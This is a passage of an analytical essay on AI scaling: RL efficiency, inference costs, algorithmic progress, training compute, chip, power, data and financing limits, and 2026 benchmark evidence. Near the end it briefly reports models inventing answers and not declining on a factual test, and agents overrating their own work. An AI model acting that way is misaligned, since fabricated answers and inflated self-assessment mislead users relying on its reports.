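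The timing is less clear than that comparison suggests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. On METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date may be imprecise because there are so few frontier releases, and Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the April date is right, however, something other than long reasoning had already begun to speed up progress.

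The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found strong evidence of it in three of four measures, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check many answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to RL. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts, without outside tools, to submit working code for an unusual machine learning task, and labs have had little reason to train for that. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

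### How little a model learns from each attempt

RL worked surprisingly well for a method that provides a model with very little information for the computation it uses. Toby Ord gives the calculation in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

During pretraining, the model predicts each token and then receives the correct one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so an untrained model could learn at most that much from each token. Later in training, the model already predicts most tokens fairly well, and Ord estimates that each one then provides about 3 bits.

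In RL on a pass-or-fail task, a model learns at most one bit from each attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or a thirty-thousandth of what late pretraining provides. Attempts at long software tasks may take a million tokens, which lowers the fraction to about a three-millionth. The model can learn a full bit only if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the average attempt provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, because the result is rarely a surprise.

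Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that he doesn't know how much it actually learns. A lab can get more information out of an attempt by giving partial credit. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a message board comment, whereas whether a program works almost always matters to the person who asked for it. Returns also don't have to shrink as a lab adds RL, even if each token yields little information. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative per token, it would need 10,000 times the computation at every level, and each further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. But returns shrink if attempts get longer during training, as they often do when tasks get harder.

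Ord attributes RL's success to its making models much better at a narrow range of tasks. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became far better than people at particular Atari games, but training a program on one game usually made it harder for it to learn another. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities their developers hadn't looked for. Ord expects fewer of these surprises as labs rely more on RL. The WeirdML result fits this, though a single benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

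### Whether longer reasoning is too expensive to last

Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of a longer chain of reasoning, which the lab has to pay for with every answer. He points out that this cost, unlike the cost of training, can't be spread over more answers. If a lab spends $100 million on training and the model gives 10 billion answers, training costs one cent per answer, and less if people use the model more. If longer reasoning raises the cost of computing an answer from 1 cent to 30 cents, the lab pays the extra 29 cents on every answer, however many customers it has.

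He based his estimate of the returns on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

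Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely through longer answers but doubts both of Ord's conclusions. Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. Better methods can also change those slopes. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added computation as an older one, although the experiments were far smaller than o1.

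Epoch AI also thinks the extra cost of reasoning is mostly temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by only about two-thirds in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the general trend is a five- to tenfold fall each year. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the small models that make answers cheap tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

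The cost per task can also rise simply because models are doing bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests comparing the cost with what a person would charge. Suppose a model does a $100 job for $3, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $30. The successor's job costs ten times more, but both models cost 3% of what a person would charge, and a lab could repeat that kind of progress for a long time. If the successor instead needed $30 to do the $100 job well, the gain in ability would come from spending more on inference compute, and further gains of that kind would soon cost as much as hiring a person.

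Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but that some advances, such as those behind the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did use much more computation relative to human cost. The graphs in its post use invented data, so they only illustrate the distinction. METR's task data give some support to Redwood's view. When frontier models succeed at tasks near the limit of their ability, they typically cost about 3% as much as human labor, and that share hasn't risen from one model to the next. But these costs are estimated from token counts and list prices, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

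More than a year after Ord's essays, growth in ability hasn't slowed. Epoch AI's index rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 14 points a year. But Ord could still be right about RL, because pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026 and may have replaced RL as the main source of gains as RL became more expensive.

### The contribution of better methods

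Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI combined the trend in ability with data on how much computation frontier models used, and attributed to software the progress that computation didn't explain. "Software" can therefore include better pretraining data and RL methods, as well as any benefit from longer answers that the training figures don't account for.

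We can turn the sixfold figure into a rough estimate of software's share of the gain if we assume that six times the computation is worth as much as software that is six times more efficient. When a lab increases its training computation fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the largest runs, software accounts for 53% of the combined gain (ln 6 divided by ln 30). Many leading models grew much more slowly, and for a lab that only tripled its training computation in two and a half years, software's share is 80%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess in the same range, that algorithmic progress is perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress.

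However, some methods are valuable only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A lab that never trained large models would hardly notice the improvement. A real example is the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew as researchers scaled both up, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If a lab adopts such a method and increases its computation at the same time, most of the gain comes from combining the two.

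Labs also need computation to find better methods. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. But he thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains, and that total training computation is now a much weaker indicator of ability than loss is.

### How much computation the Claude models used

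The strongest support for Kaplan's view comes from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who said that most of the 2026 Claude models, even some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish also attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data.

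backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes RL and other post-training. So Anthropic didn't stay under the threshold by leaving out those stages.

But "most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic releases several small models for each large one. The disclosure doesn't give a figure for any particular model or cover unreleased ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of frontier models, argues that Mythos and Fable may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the models that advanced the frontier with less compute would be earlier versions of Opus.

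His figures show how a lab could need both better methods and larger runs. He supposes Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods Anthropic developed afterward make computation about three times as effective. Anthropic could then match Fable 5 with 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would need more to match Fable 5.2. He guesses the run Anthropic has delayed until January will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times his figure for Fable 5. These figures are one outsider's guesses, and he lowered several of them after reading the disclosure.

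Anthropic made a similar statement in early 2025, telling a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The index score of Anthropic's best released model has since risen by 39 points. Even if its largest models passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the company made at least some of that progress without doing so.

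OpenAI seems to have used far more computation. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than nine times the threshold that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same on Anthropic's index as GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, but if Nesov is right about Opus 5.5, those two models differ in computation by less than a factor of nine. The ranking is also incomplete, because Epoch AI has no estimate for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones.

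Kaplan expects size to matter even less in future. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. That would weaken any law that identifies frontier models by their training computation. Anthropic's own plans for its next pretraining run will be an early test of this forecast.

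### What "bigger is better" means now

A larger base model is still better when the methods and data are the same. Kaplan's comparisons don't contradict this, and GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o supports it. But larger pretraining runs alone probably account for less than half of the gain in ability since 2024. Ivanov estimates that only about half of recent progress goes along with lower loss, and some of that half comes from better pretraining methods. The evidence for this is weaker for closed models than for open-weight ones, and weakest for OpenAI in 2026, when its models' loss fell fastest and it may have greatly increased its training computation.

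Size is therefore a poor way to compare models from different labs or years. It is more useful to a lab choosing its next step, but the best choice depends on how much computation the lab already uses for each stage of training. When RL took 1% as much computation as pretraining, a lab could do ten times as much RL and increase its total training computation by only 9%. Once RL takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Sutskever said in late 2025 that labs had passed that point. Labs have mostly lost the option of scaling up RL with little extra computation instead of doing a larger pretraining run, which may be one reason OpenAI returned to pretraining.

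A larger base model may also be better for a lab that wants broad ability. If Ord is right that RL mainly improves the tasks a lab trains on, more RL will do little for customers whose work wasn't included in the training. Labs can widen the range of tasks, but they have to build or collect each one, whereas a larger pretraining run improves predictions across everything in the training text.

A lab's total computing power matters more than the size of its largest run. OpenAI's research computing in 2025, for example, probably cost many times as much as GPT-4.5's final run. A lab can use its chips to test methods, generate data and train large models that it never sells, then release a small model that benefits from this work. The computation counted as training for the released model would include very little of it.

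## Whether chips, power, data and money allow larger runs

Several labs already have enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly larger than any run that outsiders know of. Runs a hundred times larger would need chips, power plants and training data that labs don't have yet.

### From computation to chips and megawatts

Researchers usually compare AI hardware in H100 equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) defines one H100 equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. During training, a chip runs well below its rated speed because it often waits for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic.

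Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from 2024, reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s in 72 days. That works out to about 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed. At 40% utilization, the estimate for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP goes like this:

1. One H100 equivalent does 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 useful operations a second, or about 6.84 × 10¹⁹ a day.
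2. The run takes 10²⁷ / (6.84 × 10¹⁹), or about 14.6 million chip-days.
3. To finish in 100 days, the lab needs about 146,000 H100 equivalents.
4. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis with recent Nvidia chips, has about 1.112 million H100 equivalents and 946 MW of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is 0.85 kW each, so the run draws about 124 MW.

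Cooling and other overheads add about 20%, bringing the total to roughly 150 MW. The answer depends heavily on utilization:

| Utilization | H100 equivalents for a 100-day run | Power for computing equipment | Days using all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 292,000 | 249 MW | 26 |
| 30% | 195,000 | 166 MW | 18 |
| 40% | 146,000 | 124 MW | 13 |
| 50% | 117,000 | 100 MW | 11 |

The 20% row is realistic. An H100 is half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, so a lab that matches Meta's 40% utilization at 16 bits gets 20% of the 8-bit speed. It's also harder to keep the chips busy when training at 8 bits, because the arithmetic speeds up but the memory and network don't. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, which it trained mostly at 8 bits, imply a utilization of about 17%.

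A lab could make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, but Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, labs will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

### Sharing the chips

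A lab rarely gives all its chips to one run. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. It also estimated, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A third of those could do 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days at 40% utilization, or 52 days at 20%, if they could all work on the same model. A lack of chips therefore doesn't explain why labs train most of their models with far less compute.

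Training runs and customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, and that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year. If a third of its chips earned that money, each brought in about $44,000 a year. Moving 146,000 of those chips from customers to training for 100 days would then lose about $1.8 billion in sales. This figure is very rough, because the lab would cut the least valuable uses first, but it suggests that the lost sales could exceed the cost of the run itself.

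### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each input would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several connected sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay as information passes through a model's layers and between chips. Training has to process batches one after another, because each batch changes the parameters that the next one uses. In a large enough run, these delays would add up to more than nine months no matter how many chips the lab had.

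Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, consistent with compute growing fourfold a year. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

The forecast has held up well so far. Starting from Meta's run in July 2024, fourfold annual growth leads to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the fall of 2026, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶. The match is partly luck, because growth has been uneven. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had already used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That was three times the trend's value for that date, and the known record has less than doubled since. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year for four years.

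Supply has grown faster than the study required. Epoch AI expected data center campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and Colossus 2 had nearly reached 1 GW by August 2026. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. Under Epoch AI's June 2026 projections, that growth would slow to a doubling about every ten months, from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028.

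### Chips and memory

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one lab can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply has to reach about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. The computing power they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues, the total would pass 100 million in 2027.

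That growth depends on making high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and on joining the memory and processor in one package. Both steps are hard to speed up. In 2024, Epoch AI considered both to be tighter limits than processor production. Memory has since risen from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also named shortages of memory and packaging among the limits on data centers in its November 2026 outlook.

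Chinese developers face a much tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, when the lower speed of Huawei's chips will start to matter more.

### Power

In *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of that outlook, the IEA projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double their 2025 use. Epoch AI's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about 6 GW. If it lasted seven months, it would use about 31 terawatt-hours, or 3% of the IEA's total. In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

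The world can generate that much electricity, but delivering it to one place is much harder. In the United States, Epoch AI found in 2024 that new power plants waited about five years for a grid connection and that transmission lines took about ten years to build. Developers can build a data center in under two years. The IEA reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply.

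Labs can pay to generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. xAI powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the equipment and fuel to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a lab that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

A lab can also spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Even if the sites were on opposite sides of the United States, signals would take about 0.11 seconds to make the two round trips each update needs. That would allow 240 million updates in 300 days, far more than a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. The connections also have to carry a huge amount of data, but Epoch AI considered this a fairly simple engineering problem compared with finding the power.

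The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly show whether power or chips will run short first. Labs can partly avoid local power shortages by choosing another site, but they all depend on the same few suppliers of memory and chip packaging. Chips therefore look like the tighter limit for the next year or two, although Epoch AI ranked power as the tighter one.

### Data

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 83 trillion at the ratio of 41 that Meta calculated for Llama 3. The largest training sets known in 2024 had about 15 trillion.

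Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion if private data counts. All 500 trillion would be enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But much of the web is junk, and FineWeb, a public dataset, contains only about 15% of the text it was drawn from. If a lab keeps a fifth of the web, it has 100 trillion tokens, enough for a run of only about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

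The lab can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured what this costs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over a text work almost as well as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass adds less. In their formula, a text of U tokens that the model reads once and then repeats r times is worth

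U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

tokens of new text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, ten passes 7.8 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Because the computation a lab can use grows with the square of the data, four passes over the 100 trillion tokens would support a run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and ten passes about 2 × 10²⁹. These are long extrapolations from small models, but they suggest that repetition could stretch the text to roughly the size Epoch AI forecast.

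Epoch AI's central estimate is that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, though it is unclear how much they would improve a model's use of language. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, predicting that natural text will run out at around the same time as growth in computation slows, between 2027 and 2029.

Labs can also have models write training text. This is most useful where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, because the lab can generate many answers and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI estimated how much computation the writing would take if the new model were trained with ten times as much computation as the older model that writes the text. To make the text good enough, the older model reasons at length, using about ten times the usual computation for each token, or 20 operations per parameter. The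 new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs six operations for each, or 19 for every parameter of the older model. Writing the text therefore takes about as much computation as training on it, which doubles the total the lab needs.

Two studies from 2025 found that rewriting existing text helps. The Kimi K2 team trained models on encyclopedia text and tested them on short factual questions. The models answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With a lot of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and generated textbooks alone often did worse.

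These results support using synthetic text to supplement human writing, but they don't show that it can replace it. The experiments were also much smaller than frontier runs. Leading labs don't publish how much synthetic text they use, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses fell in 2026, so a shortage of text hasn't stopped their base models from improving.

### Money

Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion, so the 146,000 H100 equivalents in the estimate above represent about $4.7 billion of equipment and buildings. If the equipment and buildings last four years, 100 days of use costs about $320 million, or twice that at 20% utilization. That fits Poleg's estimate in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. At the same prices, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $64 billion. If chips keep getting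 30% more cost-effective each year, that falls to a little over $20 billion by 2030.

The labs' total bills are much larger. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025 and twice its annual rate of revenue in February. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. By May its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so sales could cover that bill. As recently as December 2025, Anthropic's own optimistic projections showed a loss for the year of $5.2 billion, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI cites.

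Labs have found lenders willing to pay for equipment before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a larger company that helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Investors provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection and charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

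Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on the leading labs. The Information, however, called capital the main bottleneck after a panel with executives from the cloud companies CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. Both could be right, because such cloud companies have to raise money to build capacity before they can rent it out, and not all of them can count on a company like Google or Broadcom to guarantee their debts.

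The largest technology companies are also reaching the limit of what they can fund from their own income. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at five of them would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Money becomes a harder limit later in the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's chips, about 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Once they have most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require total spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. Even doubling would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's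 current output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that, *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now.

### What the spending shows

OpenAI expects its data center capacity to grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 10 GW in 2027. It wouldn't plan this unless it expected to find profitable uses for much more computation. But the plans are only weak evidence that OpenAI expects larger pretraining runs to be worthwhile, because the chips have other uses.

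Anthropic was more cautious at first. In December 2025, Amodei said that some companies were "YOLO-ing" and taking too much risk. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that underestimating demand will probably hurt Anthropic. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI had spent on computation in 2025. Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, so it probably wanted much of this capacity to serve customers. xAI rented out Colossus 1 instead of using it to train its own models, though it was also expanding Colossus 2.

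## Whether the predicted failures have persisted

Labs will get a poor return on those chips if language models can't overcome the weaknesses that critics of scaling have pointed out. Between 2022 and 2025, the critics predicted that larger models would keep failing on unfamiliar problems, making basic mistakes and learning badly from experience. Tests from 2026 provide evidence about most of these predictions, but the least about learning from experience.

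### New mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

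Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls asking Amodei two years earlier why models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas across fields to make discoveries. He thinks they now do so all the time in mathematics. One of his examples is an OpenAI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. No training text contained a solution, so this was the kind of problem that Gary Marcus had expected larger models to keep struggling with.

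A few famous proofs could still give a flattering picture. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed selection bias in reports of AI discoveries. OpenAI's October results are more useful because we know roughly how many problems the company tried. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model failed on most of the problems, which mathematicians had not solved either.

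The Riemann proof also bears on Yann LeCun's argument that small errors ruin long answers. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the whole proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. Claude could succeed because Lean rejects bad steps, which Claude can then replace. LeCun's argument therefore fails where a program can check the work, though the success is partly due to that program. Marcus, who wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, could reasonably count this in his favor. One of his tests was to write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. The Riemann proof is 1,700 times as long, but Lean could check it, whereas no checker can confirm that an ordinary program does everything its user wanted.

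These results weigh most against the critics' strongest claim, that neural networks trained this way can never reach general intelligence, because they remove one of the main reasons for believing it. They don't count against the mildest claim, because the models that produced the proofs relied on RL and a lot of time to reason as well as pretraining. Better base models probably helped, since Pachocki says OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but the proofs don't show how much.

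Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. A lab can train a model on whether its proofs are right, but there is no such test for a new concept. When Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worth having, which is too long for a lab to wait for a training score. Writing a good essay or running a department presents a milder form of the same difficulty.

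### Easy questions

Models that prove famous theorems still fail questions that most people can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 such questions collected at Google, for example how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four. Those in each set require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Kelly's group kept a question only if at least one recent model had failed it, and kept a set only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. People typically took about a minute to answer.

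The group gave each model six tries at every question, without tools. From these they calculated how often the model would be right on one try, and how often it would get a whole set right if it had to answer all four questions correctly four times each:

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, mathematics and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
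| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and it answered 92.4% of questions correctly on all 16 tries. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be only 70%. It is higher because Astra mostly fails the same few questions every time.

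The result doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. One person working alone answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models, and nobody had to answer the same question repeatedly. People and models do make different mistakes. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas, but people found them easy.

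Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbols but by only 3 on vision. This fits LeCun's view that a system trained mainly on text will understand the physical world poorly. About 8% of the errors give Marcus some support. In these, a model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle in which a crucial detail had been changed. His small network made the same sort of mistake when it copied even numbers correctly but not odd ones.

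Both weaknesses are shrinking without the new kinds of system that LeCun and Marcus want. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher on consistency than Fable 5.1, released about three months earlier. Its base model's loss on code was only slightly lower, and we can't tell from that whether the gain came from a better base model or from later training. Size seems to help, since the labs' smallest models usually do worst, but Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Carbon. Marcus's complaint persists in a milder form, in that a user can't predict which easy question a model will get wrong.

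Models also differ greatly in how often they make up an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the firm counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In fall 2026 the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If each model failed to answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would make up about 18 answers and Argon about one.

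Astra is the most consistent of these four models on the easy questions but the worst at declining questions it can't answer, so a more capable model isn't automatically more honest about what it knows. The wide spread among the models is most likely due to later training, in which a lab can reward a model for declining to answer. Guessing is therefore a poor example of either a failure built into neural networks or one that scale will cure.

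### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do work that somebody has paid for. It uses 240 finished projects, bought mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

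In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By the following summer Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both passed about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Some of the early failures were caused by the way the agents were tested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents in the first tests had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The testers now allow 24 hours and provide a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that criticizes the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

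These tools explain only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents but scored only 4%. In the summer tests, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of setup, though the testers gave it a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more. So the models themselves improved a lot. Some of that improvement may come from inference compute. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 used 275 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, almost four times the median for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

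The Center for AI Safety also found that the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. If errors compound as LeCun argues, the models should have done worse on those projects, though a project that takes a person many hours may take a model few steps. That summer, the models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

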